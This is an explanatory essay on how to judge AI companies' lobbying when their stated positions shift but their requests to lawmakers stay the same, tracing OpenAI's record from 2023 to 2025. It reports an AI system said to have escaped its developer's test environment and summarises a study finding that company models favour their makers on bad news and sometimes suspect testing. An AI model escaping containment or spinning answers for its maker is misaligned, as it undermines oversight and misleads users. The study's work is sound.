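# How far to trust AI companies' stated principles when their policy positions change and their requests do not

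## What does it mean for a position to reverse while the request stays the same?

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, also help shape the laws that govern them. They testify to legislatures, answer government consultations, pay lobbyists and fund campaigns. They describe themselves as committed to safety, or to sharing their technology openly, and officials often start from those descriptions. Between 2023 and 2026, several of these companies changed what they said about regulation, in some cases within months. Critics replied that the companies were still asking lawmakers for much the same things.

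The best-known contrast comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In May 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a Senate committee that a US or global agency license the most powerful AI systems (PBS, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2023). In a March 2025 submission to the White House, the company asked for "relief" from the 781 AI bills that state lawmakers had introduced that year (OpenAI, 2025).

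A person can want a strict federal licence and no state laws at the same time, so this apparent about-face may not be one. The clearer conflict is that Altman had spoken of requirements, whereas companies would join the 2025 scheme on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". We need more precise terms than "flip-flop" to describe what changed and whether anything stayed the same.

### Five things that debate runs together

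A principle is a general commitment that a company says guides it, such as putting safety before speed. A position is its stated view on a policy question, such as whether AI developers should need a licence. The justification is the reason it gives, and the request is the specific legal or government action it asks for, such as a clause, an exemption or a subsidy. Conduct is what the company does. A reversal is a change from one position to an incompatible one, shown by two dated statements on the same question.

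Tern is an invented company that trains large language models. In January it says on its website that safety comes before speed. Tern's position is that developers of the most capable models should need a federal licence, because these models could help someone build a weapon. It asks Congress for one clause, which would stop states from writing their own safety rules for these models. Tern tests every new model for six weeks before release.

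Suppose Tern changes one thing at a time. It could change its principle by replacing its slogan with "AI for everyone". It could reverse its position by announcing that licences are unnecessary because publishing test results would deal with the weapons problem just as well, while keeping its slogan and still asking for the clause about the states. It could keep backing licences but change its justification, defending them as a way to keep American models out of Chinese hands. It could change its request by dropping the clause and telling Congress that states should be free to add stricter rules. Or it could change its practice by cutting testing from six weeks to six days without telling anyone. A careful reader of everything Tern had published or sent to Congress would notice all of these changes except the cut in testing.

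Real companies seldom change just one thing at a time. In an Axios interview, *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer explained the company's 2025 proposals by speaking of a "vibe shift" and said that the biggest risk might be missing the opportunity. That justification was new, but it doesn't establish that a principle changed, because a company can continue to put safety first while coming to think the danger is smaller than it had feared.

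### Four combinations of position and request

The critics' charge concerns two of the five, the position and the request. Each can change or stay the same, which gives four cases, and each case raises a different suspicion.

| | Request unchanged | Request changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Position unchanged** | A settled view, or one that has never cost the company anything | A retreat to what lawmakers will pass, or a request at odds with the public view |
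| **Position changed** | A position picked to serve the request | A real change of mind, or a new audience |

A company that reverses its position and keeps its request invites the most distrust. If Tern wanted the clause because it believed in federal licences, it should have reconsidered the clause when it gave up on licences. When Tern keeps asking for the clause after dropping that reason, people naturally suspect that it wanted the clause first and looked for reasons afterwards. That would be strategic advocacy, which means choosing arguments for their effect on policy, whether or not the speaker believes them.

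The inference can fail. A single national rulebook appeals to people who want strict rules, because one regulator can develop the expertise to enforce them, and to people who want light rules, because one set is cheaper to follow. Someone can switch from wanting strict rules to wanting light ones in good faith and still ask for a single national rulebook.

When a company keeps its position but changes its request, the direction of the change matters. Suppose Tern still argues publicly for licences. If it asks a committee for a register of developers because the licensing bill has failed, it is probably just asking for what it thinks can pass. If it instead asks the committee to exempt models of exactly the size it sells, the request undercuts its position.

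When a company's position and request both change, timing is the main evidence of why. The change may follow something the company learned about its models, or it may follow a change of government. OpenAI appears to be such a case, since it first called for a licensing agency and later for relief from state bills. Lehane's account fits either explanation. He told Axios that people had become "more aware and educated" about the technology, and also that OpenAI's work was "intersecting with where the administration is going".

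A company that changes neither gives an observer the least to work with. Convictions that happen to pay are easy to keep.

Whether a request stays the same depends on how precisely one describes it. "Keep the states out" in return for a federal licence and "keep the states out" in return for voluntary cooperation are the same request only if one ignores the terms. Critics have a reason to prefer the broad description and companies the detailed one, so anyone coding the documents has to decide which to use before reading them.

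Another, looser complaint is that a company's *interest* never changes. This is nearly always true, but it proves little, because a company can really change its request out of self-interest. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes how this happened with car emissions. California set the first American limits in the early 1960s. Carmakers opposed them, then argued that California was a special case that nobody else needed to follow, and called for national standards only once New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own rules. The carmakers presumably wanted as few rules as possible throughout, but their request did change, and the change had consequences. In 1965 Congress gave the executive branch the power to write emissions rules for the entire country.

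### Why governments rely on what companies say about themselves

Officials who want to check what a company says about itself start at a disadvantage. An unreleased model sits on the company's servers. The company runs most of the tests and decides which results to publish, and its private conversations with lawmakers usually have no public transcript.

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) told senators that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 before release, that GPT-4 refused to produce disallowed content more than 99% of the time, and that a nonprofit fully controlled the company's commercial arm. The footnotes to the testing and refusal claims cite OpenAI's own publications. The figures may well have been right, and OpenAI had let outside experts test the model before launch. But a senator who doubted the 99% figure had little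 other evidence to check it against, and even less for any model then in training.

What happens inside a company before it releases an AI system has since become a public issue. In July 2026 Representative Erin Houchin said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

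By that summer the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published proposals for outside testing of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* called this a break from the industry's "old self-reporting standard". With outside testing, a government would learn more about the models but not much about the companies' motives, since the largest companies already have the lawyers and security staff to get through certification and their smaller rivals do not. Critics fear regulatory capture, in which rules written for safety end up protecting the incumbents. So asking for regulation does not show that a company is acting on principle.

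### The bills

Five pieces of legislation recur in the companies' statements.

- California's SB 1047 would have required developers of large models, and the firms that supply their computing power, to put safeguards in place against catastrophic harm, under a new state Board of Frontier Models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, in a message from the Office of the Governor of California (2024).
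- California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, makes the largest developers publish a safety framework, meaning a policy on which dangers they test for and what they will then do, and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after the veto, as announced in Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).
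- New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also became law in late 2025, the Daily Herald reported. Lawmakers have since overhauled it, and the amended version, which closely resembles SB 53, takes effect in January 2027.
- Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, which no state had required before. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.
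- The federal FRONTIER Act would require published frameworks and audits nationwide, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Its sponsors introduced it on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in a House committee.

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, sets out the template that the three state laws share. The laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place the heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They define "catastrophic" roughly as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. California and New York require no independent audit, so their regulators still rely largely on what the developer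 has written.

SB 1047 went further than the laws that followed. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reports that it would have imposed a form of liability on developers, and that OpenAI and others in Silicon Valley opposed it. SB 53 is mostly about disclosure. So a company that opposed the 2024 bill and accepted the 2025 one has not necessarily reversed its position.

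### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Preemption is the rule that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins and Pepper, 2023), written for the Congressional Research Service, explains that the rule rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause and that Congress can invoke it expressly or leave courts to infer it from a statute.

The most important factor in judging a company's request is how much room the federal law leaves states. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states go further. Under the Clean Water Act, for example, ChangeLab Solutions (2025) notes that states may adopt, and have adopted, stricter water standards than the federal ones. A federal ceiling forbids states from going further. *Understanding Federal Preemption* (Duke Sanford School of Public Policy, 2022) gives the example of the federal law on cigarette labelling and advertising,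 which displaces state and local rules.

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, auditing and independent verification, or incident reporting. The clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). States would keep their laws protecting minors, generally applicable laws, and rules on how people and businesses use AI.

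In July 2025 the Senate defeated a moratorium that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws and put no federal rule in their place. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that preempting state law this way would have been unusual, because Congress has typically set a substantive federal rule when it has overridden state law on a new technology. A company that says it "supports preemption" has therefore told lawmakers little unless it also says which subjects it means, whether states could go further, and what federal duty it would accept in exchange.

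### Where companies make their requests

Testimony is the most visible channel, and the one where a company has the most reason to talk about its values. The details of a request can shift even within a single appearance. In writing, Altman suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements". According to reports of his spoken remarks, he also suggested an agency to grant the licences.

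Written submissions are usually more specific than spoken statements. TechTarget reported that the White House received more than 8,700 submissions on its 2025 AI plan, including one in which Google asked for federal policy to preempt "a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development". Few members of the public read these submissions, which makes them a useful check on what executives say on camera.

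Trade associations speak for many companies. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, opposed New York's RAISE Act, but an outsider cannot easily tell which members pressed for that and which went along. Companies also send lawmakers private drafts of bills or amendments. These drafts contain the request in its most exact form, but the public sees them only if somebody publishes or leaks them.

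AI companies and their executives also spend money on political campaigns. In August 2025, backers including Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) with more than $100 million behind it. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into committees of its own. These groups' advertisements need not mention AI, so an observer has to infer the request from which candidates the groups support and oppose.

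## How can a change of position be documented so that others can check it?

A change of position can be documented through content analysis, a method used by social scientists. The researcher gathers the company's statements by a rule that others can follow, writes down a set of categories and the rules for applying them, and checks whether a second person who follows the rules gets the same results. A few selected quotations are not enough, because a company that spends three years testifying, answering consultations and writing to governors will contradict itself somewhere, and both its critics and its spokesman can find quotations that support their case.

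### The procedure

For a company's policy positions, the work has six steps.

1. Write the policy question so that a document can answer it with a yes or a no. "Is Tern in favour of regulation?" is too vague for Tern, the invented AI company described earlier. "Should a developer need a federal licence to release a frontier model?" will do. Decide now, before reading anything, how broadly to describe requests.
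2. Collect every dated primary document on that question, using a search that someone else could rerun. That means transcripts, consultation responses, letters about bills and company posts. A news report can lead to a document but shouldn't stand in for it. Keep the documents that turn out to take no position, and count them.
3. Archive each document on the day of collection. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores dated snapshots of web pages, gives readers a copy that the company can't edit.
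4. Code the position, the justification and the request in separate columns, with a quotation behind each code. "No position" and "unclear" need codes of their own, or coders will force vague sentences into "support" or "oppose".
5. Have a second person code the same documents blind. This coder should not see the first coder's answers or know what the researcher expects to find. Removing company names and dates, and shuffling the documents, makes it harder to guess.
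6. Publish the table, together with the coding rules, the quotations, the archive links and the cases on which the coders disagreed.

For Tern, two rows of the finished table might look like this.

| Date | Document | Is a licence needed? | Justification | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Testimony to a committee | Yes | Models could help someone build a weapon | Stop states from writing their own safety rules |
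| 3 October | Reply to a federal consultation | No, published test results are enough | Models could help someone build a weapon | Stop states from writing their own safety rules |

Tern has reversed its position and kept its request. Its defenders can dispute that finding on specific grounds. They might point out that the January witness was talking only about models that can design weapons, while the October reply covered every large model. If so, the question in step one was not specific enough and the pair doesn't count as a reversal. The table can't show why Tern changed its mind, so a researcher who added a column for motives would be recording guesses.

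### How much do two coders really agree?

Two people who sort the same statements will agree on some of them by luck. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the coders did no better than chance.

Suppose two coders sort 200 statements into "support" and "not support". They agree on 85% of the statements, and each marks 70% as "support". If they had sorted at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "support" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the statements and "not support" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa, the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the coders achieved, is (0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.64.

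Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly all the statements get the same label. This is a real risk with AI companies, since hardly any of them will speak against safety. Suppose two coders each mark 95 of 100 statements as "supports safety" and agree on 92. The agreement expected by chance is 0.905, so kappa is only about 0.16. A reversal would show up among the nine statements that at least one coder marked as something else, and the coders agreed on only one of those.

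If kappa is low, the coding rules usually need rewriting. Two coders with the same prejudice can agree on the wrong codes, so a high kappa doesn't prove that the codes are right.

### The ExxonMobil precedent

The best model for this kind of work is a study of the oil company ExxonMobil. After journalists published internal documents about what Exxon knew of climate change, the company accused them of cherry-picking and issued a challenge: "Read all of these documents and make up your own mind." Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, responded by gathering 187 documents, including the internal papers, the scientific publications ExxonMobil had listed in its defence, and advertorials (paid advertisements laid out like opinion articles) from *The New York Times*.

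They coded each document on whether it treated climate change as real and human-caused, as serious, and as solvable. For the first question, they coded individual passages and then gave the whole document one overall label, such as "acknowledge", "doubt" or "acknowledge and doubt". One author coded every document, then both independently coded a random sample of 36, about 19% of the total, and agreed on 89% of the overall labels. Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but also works with more than two coders, was 0.85. They published the quotations behind every code.

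The percentages below leave out documents that took no position on whether humans were causing warming.

| Type of document | Collected | Took a position | Acknowledged human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) |
| Internal | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 (81%) expressed doubt. The authors concluded that ExxonMobil had misled the public.

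The 80% for internal papers depends heavily on one rule. Scientists in 1982 had good reason to be unsure whether warming had begun, so Supran and Oreskes excused doubts that warming was real in documents up to 1990, and doubts about its human cause up to 1995. By their account, the UN's climate panel first reached each conclusion in those years. Without this rule, 17% of the internal papers that took a position acknowledged human-caused warming without also doubting it, 61% did both, and 22% expressed only doubt. The contrast with the advertorials is then weaker, but it remains. Readers can check this because Supran and Oreskes reported the results with and without the rule. Anyone coding AI companies' statements will need a similar rule, because a company that thought a danger remote in 2023 may have had good reasons to think otherwise by 2026.

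Timing is another weakness. All but two of the internal papers predate the panel's 1990 report, and the advertorials run from 1989 to 2004, so the company could have changed its mind in between. The scientific papers are better evidence on this point because some contradicted advertorials from the same year.

### ExxonMobil's objections

ExxonMobil hired Kimberly Neuendorf, a communications professor at Cleveland State University, to review the study. She found "fundamental errors", according to Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change*. The investigators did the coding themselves, and one of them, Naomi Oreskes, had announced her view on Twitter two years earlier. Asked whether Exxon had deliberately misled the public, she wrote "Of course they did!" Neuendorf also objected that the study had treated Exxon and Mobil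 as one company, although they merged only in 1999, and that content analysis can't establish how a statement affects the public.

In 2020 Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, took the dispute to the journal that had published the study. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* (2020) reported that he argued the study covered a tiny share of Mobil's advertorials, from a collection Greenpeace had assembled.

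Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* that at most 4% of the companies' advertorials in the newspaper took any position on climate change, so the relevant sample was bound to be small. They also complained that Swarup had said Neuendorf's review was done at ExxonMobil's "request" without disclosing that the company had paid for it.

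Supran and Oreskes gave a better answer by repeating the search for an addendum published the same month. They searched a newspaper archive for Exxon and Mobil advertisements containing any of 13 climate-related words, ran a second search aimed at the companies' regular Thursday slot, and found 1,448 advertisements. Eight research assistants screened most of them for relevance, and the authors coded the 267 that remained. Of the 39 advertorials from 1989 to 2004 that took a position, 28 (72%) expressed doubt and 8 (21%) acknowledged human-caused warming. So the original sample had exaggerated the contrast somewhat, but the finding held up.

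The complaint about the merger was stronger than the study acknowledged. Mobil had placed the advertorials that appeared before 1999, while the internal papers and research in the study came mostly from Exxon. A gap between one company's research and another's advertising isn't evidence that either was two-faced. The complaint was later answered with Mobil's own papers, including a 1983 status report that discussed the greenhouse effect, and with evidence that the merged company had continued to publish doubt about climate change.

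Using assistants did not make the coding blind, because they only screened for relevance and the researchers still assigned the final codes. Publishing the quotations is a partial remedy, since it lets a sceptic recode the documents. A study of AI companies could avoid the dispute altogether by hiring coders with no stake in the answer.

Neuendorf was also right that codes can't show whether anyone was deceived. The coding showed that the advertorials expressed doubt and the research papers did not, but inferring from this that ExxonMobil misled the public requires evidence about what the company knew and what readers would have understood.

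Each side drew attention to the other's funding, and the press coverage shows why it helps to check the original source. The Washington Free Beacon's *New Study Undermines Accusation ExxonMobil Tried to Mislead Public on Climate Change* named the Rockefeller Foundation as a funder of the original study, while Inside Climate News named the Rockefeller Brothers Fund. In their own disclosure, Supran and Oreskes named Harvard and the Rockefeller Family Fund, which is separate from both of the Rockefeller organisations named in the press.

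### Do tobacco and oil tell us anything about AI?

The comparison with tobacco and oil entered AI policy through *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom commissioned in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) used the two industries to argue that governments should get independent checks on what companies say about risk.

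In 1954, tobacco manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty about whether smoking was harmful, while their own research confirmed that it was. Federal labelling began in 1966 and required one line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Companies had lobbied for that line and against stronger warnings, such as a South Dakota proposal to print a skull and crossbones on the packet. The weaker federal rule then overrode the states' efforts, a precedent that opponents of preemption in AI might well cite.

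In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, published a booklet that played down climate risks. Six months earlier, a Stanford engineer had told the institute's private task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Bommasani and colleagues concluded that outside assessment could have given policymakers that evidence when they needed it.

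They added that they were not suggesting that AI companies share the motives of tobacco and oil companies. Some commenters on the draft still thought the comparison was unfair. These commenters said AI companies are more cooperative than the tobacco and oil companies were, because they publish safety reports, invite outsiders to attack their models and issue frameworks for what they will do if a model becomes dangerous.

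AI companies do disclose some serious risks. OpenAI, for example, warned publicly in April 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and no cigarette company volunteered anything comparable in 1954. But a company that discloses a risk in one place may still say something different elsewhere. ExxonMobil rebutted the charge that it had hidden its research by pointing to more than 50 peer-reviewed articles by its scientists. Supran and Oreskes accepted that the research was public, but objected that the company told newspaper readers something different. An equivalent test for AI would compare a company's published risk reports with its letters to legislators from the same months.

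That test is also more practical than searching for secrets. The ExxonMobil study relied on internal papers, and outsiders have few of those from AI companies. A leaked draft bill, such as the one that comes up later in Anthropic's case, is an exception.

### What records exist for AI companies?

Nobody has yet done for AI policy what Supran and Oreskes did for climate change. Several projects cover parts of the job.

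The most systematic documentation tracks changes in vocabulary. For *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 30 research publications, from December 2015 to July 2025. They grouped related words into 75 concepts, so that "safe", "safety" and "safely" counted as one, and tallied each concept by year. They also used software to find clusters of related phrases and read the texts that mentioned ethics or carried a safety tag.

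Mentions of safety in the web articles rose from 13 in 2016 to 64 in 2022, then to 384 in 2023 and 687 in 2024. Mentions of risk reached 386 in 2024. Mentions of ethics never exceeded seven in a year. Only 16 of the 424 articles used the word "ethics" or a variant of it. The article that used it most announced a new compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included the word.

Word counts can mislead badly, as those for "policy" show. The word appeared 143 times in 2017, 10 times in 2020 and 122 times in 2024. Most of the early mentions came from reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error, where a "policy" is the rule by which a system chooses its next action. Phrases such as "usage policy" and "policy proposals" became the main uses only in the later years. The counts alone would wrongly suggest that the company lost interest in government and then regained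 it. Wilfley and colleagues caught the problem because they looked at the phrases around the word.

The study interprets the pattern as evidence of "ethics washing", meaning the use of ethical language as cover. The counts alone aren't enough to show that. They are raw totals, so some of the growth may just reflect OpenAI publishing more, and a company can mention safety 687 times whether it supports or opposes a given bill. The study does establish that OpenAI's public language shifted heavily toward safety and risk from 2023, the year Altman testified to the Senate. A study of positions would also have to examine what OpenAI wanted lawmakers to do about those risks.

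AI Lab Watch, a website that monitors the leading AI companies, records their policy positions directly on a page about company advocacy, with links to primary sources. Its record of SB 1047 includes the labels that companies themselves registered: "Oppose Unless Amended" for Google, "Concerns" for Meta and, at an early stage, "Support If Amended" for Anthropic. Coding these positions only as "support" or "oppose" would erase those differences, which readers need to judge whether a company's later statements amount to a reversal.

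The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a lobbying indicator in July 2025. It covers seven companies and three subjects: the EU's AI Act, state laws and federal preemption. Each entry gives a short account with links, so the indicator is a good place to start looking for documents. It is less useful as a record of change because it summarises each company's stance instead of listing dated statements on one question. It is also incomplete, because the institute found no public information for nine of the 21 entries, including all three for DeepSeek and all three for Zhipu AI, both Chinese companies.

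Another difficulty is that companies can rewrite web pages without telling anyone. Using the Wayback Machine, Wilfley and colleagues found that OpenAI's 2023 article "Planning for AGI and beyond" was originally tagged "Safety & Alignment". It is now tagged only "Safety". That edit is trivial and may have had a mundane cause, such as a site redesign. But a company could remove a promise from a safety framework in the same way, and the current page would not show that anything had changed.

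A tracker automates this kind of check by saving each policy page at fixed intervals and highlighting every word that differs from the previous copy. It will catch unannounced edits made after it starts running, but a person still has to decide whether each change matters, since most will be corrected typos and new links.

### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to quote only half of what a document says. An Exxon briefing from 1982 said there was "no unambiguous scientific evidence that the earth is warming", but it also estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere could raise average temperatures by 1.3 to 3.1 °C. Either statement alone would mislead, which is why the label "acknowledge and doubt" was useful and why coders should read the text around a quotation before they use it. Companies make the same mistake when defending themselves. ExxonMobil cited a few sentences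 from two advertorials against the study, and Oreskes and Supran replied in *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (2017) that both advertorials were already among the 187 documents.

AI executives often praise regulation in general and then object to a particular bill. Both statements belong in the table, in separate rows if they answer different questions.

Another kind of error is to attribute a trade association's position differently to different members. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include both Google and Meta, opposed New York's RAISE Act. The Future of Life Institute listed the association's letter under both companies, but attributed the opposition to "industry groups with ties to Google DeepMind" in Google's entry and to Meta itself, acting "through multiple affiliated groups", in Meta's. The letter alone is not evidence that Meta wanted a veto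 more than Google did.

A safer rule is to give the association its own row, list its members beside it, and change a member's recorded position only when the member signs something or speaks for itself. One reason for having associations is that they can say what their members would rather not say themselves, and this rule will miss those cases. So the table should also record whether a company publicly disagreed with its association, since silence is weak evidence of agreement.

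It can also be unclear who speaks for a company. For xAI's view of SB 1047, the institute cited a post on X in which Elon Musk, xAI's chief executive, said California should probably pass the bill. It's reasonable to treat his view as relevant because he runs the company, but coders should record that it came from a personal post, not a registered position.

No coding rule can capture private lobbying that leaves no public record. A company may tell the public one thing and a senator's staff another, and only the public statement will appear in the table. This also distorts comparisons between companies, because one that testifies often and publishes its submissions gives critics more evidence to examine, while one that lobbies quietly looks consistent. A leak has the opposite effect, exposing one company's private requests while its rivals' stay hidden. When a search finds nothing, researchers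 should at least write "no record found" rather than "no position".

### Coding with a model made by the company under study

Language models can read hundreds of submissions in minutes, while a person would need weeks. But a model might judge the company that built it too leniently. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested something close to this.

Researchers asked 21 models, three from each of seven AI companies, to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They used 25 prompts, including questions about whether an article was correct and how it reflected on the company. Other models then graded the answers from 1 to 5 for how favourable they were in language, content and completeness. The researchers had publicly registered their hypotheses and methods before they ran the main experiment.

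Comparing averages would have been misleading, because some AI models are more positive than others about everything and some stories are worse than others. The study therefore fitted a statistical model in which each score depended on the AI model answering, the story, the grader and the prompt, plus an extra term for each company. That term, called partiality, measures how much more favourable a company's models are toward its own bad news than the other factors would predict. It runs from −1 to 1. To test whether chance could explain the results, the study reshuffled the unexplained part of the scores a million times and recalculated partiality each time.

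| Company | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

For the first four companies, an effect this large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times, even after correcting for testing seven companies at once. The other three showed no detectable bias. A score of 1 would require a model to be wholly favourable about its maker and wholly unfavourable about everyone else, so the scores make the bias look smaller than it is. In response to one post about a faulty OpenAI product, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 advised the user, "Don't make this an OpenAI scandal".

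Finke and Casper couldn't say why this happens. A company might train its models to protect its reputation, either deliberately or by accident, for example by including its employees' writing in the training data. Or the models might pick up the habit by themselves. In all four companies with a significant effect, the newest model was the least partial, which could mean that the problem is fading or that newer models are better at noticing a test. In at least 23 answers, two of Anthropic's models said they suspected a test.

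This may not fully carry over to coding, because discussing a scandal in free prose leaves more room for spin than choosing between "support" and "oppose" under written rules. The paper also checked the models that did the grading for bias and found none. But that check was for favouritism toward the model that had written the answer, and the graders didn't know which company's model it was. A coder reading OpenAI's letter to a governor will usually know who wrote it. A slight bias would also skew the ambiguous cases, where one code decides whether a company has reversed its position.

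This risk already arises in the Future of Life Institute's indicator, where several links carry a tag showing that they came from ChatGPT, including some that support the entry on OpenAI. The tags don't show that ChatGPT's results were biased towards OpenAI, but nobody can tell from the indicator which articles it failed to find.

Finke and Casper suggest that researchers working on political subjects use models from more than one company, or none. A study of OpenAI's positions could use a human as the first coder and two models from other companies as additional coders, and report a kappa for each pair. If an OpenAI model then coded the same documents, any differences between its answers and the others' would also be worth publishing.

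## What did OpenAI ask of governments between 2023 and 2026?

In a little over three years, OpenAI asked Washington for a licensing agency, then for relief from state laws, and then for mandatory national safety rules. Its documents are easier to compare on two yes-or-no questions: whether a government should be able to stop a company from releasing a frontier model, and whether federal law should override state rules for such models. OpenAI's record on the first question is quite different from its record on the second.

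### 2023: a licence that the government could take away

At a Senate subcommittee hearing on May 16, 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman and two other witnesses for two or three rules they would make if they were in charge. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Altman proposed three. A new agency would license any AI project above a certain level of capability, and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass specific tests before release, such as tests of whether they could copy themselves and escape onto the internet. Independent experts would audit whether a model met the standards.

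Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the threat of being put out of business would make companies behave. "Clearly, that should be part of what an agency can do," Altman replied. Montgomery told Graham she didn't think a new agency was necessary, so the companies at the hearing did not all share Altman's position.

He told Senator Mazie Hirono, though, that the licence he proposed was for models approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, and not for the models of the time. OpenAI was therefore asking for a law that it did not expect to bind the models it was already selling. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where to draw the line, he said the easiest measure was the amount of computing power used in training, but he would have preferred a list of dangerous abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. Smaller companies and open-source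 projects would face lighter rules.

Altman justified the request by pointing to the technology's danger, saying, "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." In June, he repeated the request in writing in *Questions for the Record* (Altman, 2023). He supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models, and pointed out that governments already license air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking.

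Altman didn't ask Congress to override state laws in his opening statement, in the main round of questions or in his written answers. Marcus, arguing for international coordination, warned that companies might have to train separate models if Missouri and California had different rules. Altman then said he wanted to "echo support" for Marcus, but went on to talk only about global standards. Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Congress had never passed a law overriding the states on online privacy. In his written answers, Altman backed efforts to "harmonize" what governments expect of AI companies, but his examples were a federal risk framework and a council of American and European officials, neither of which involved overriding state laws.

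### 2024: not in California

In August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in a letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener. OpenAI (2024) supported the goal of developing frontier models safely but argued that the rules should come from the federal government rather than from "a patchwork of state laws".

OpenAI's main justification was national security. The bill dealt with chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and OpenAI argued that federal agencies had the expertise to manage them, while states would only compete for the few specialists available. It also warned that engineers and companies would leave California. It was content for states to make rules about deepfakes and bias in hiring, and to help build data centres and power plants.

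Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. He was nearly right, since OpenAI mentioned the bill's safety protocols and proposed Board of Frontier Models only to argue that a state should not be in charge of them. It did not call any of the safeguards unworkable, so it remained free to accept the same ones from Congress.

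Yet the federal measures that OpenAI praised in the letter were much weaker than the ones Altman had requested. OpenAI cited voluntary commitments to the White House and three bills it had endorsed. The bills would give congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute (a federal testing body), widen access to research computing, and pay for AI education. The letter did not mention licensing. The omission isn't a reversal, but a company still eager for a federal licence would have had an obvious reason to bring it up in a letter about what the federal government should do instead.

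### 2025: "relief" from the states

OpenAI's submission for President Trump's AI Action Plan, dated March 13, 2025, was the first of these documents to ask outright for preemption. OpenAI's Chris Lehane told Axios that, under the proposal, developers could volunteer to have their models tested by a remodelled AI Safety Institute and in return would get liability protection from dozens of state AI laws.

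The company now justified its request by the need to stay ahead of China. It argued that state laws risked "bogging down innovation" and undermining American leadership, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025), an opinion piece that favoured the request. Lehane told Axios that states were treating AI like social media when it was more like electricity. In 2023 Altman had listed power generation among the industries where governments require licences.

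The request was also broader than the one in the SB 1047 letter, in which OpenAI objected to state rules for frontier models but left rules on hiring and deepfakes to the states. OpenAI now wanted relief from all 781 state AI bills.

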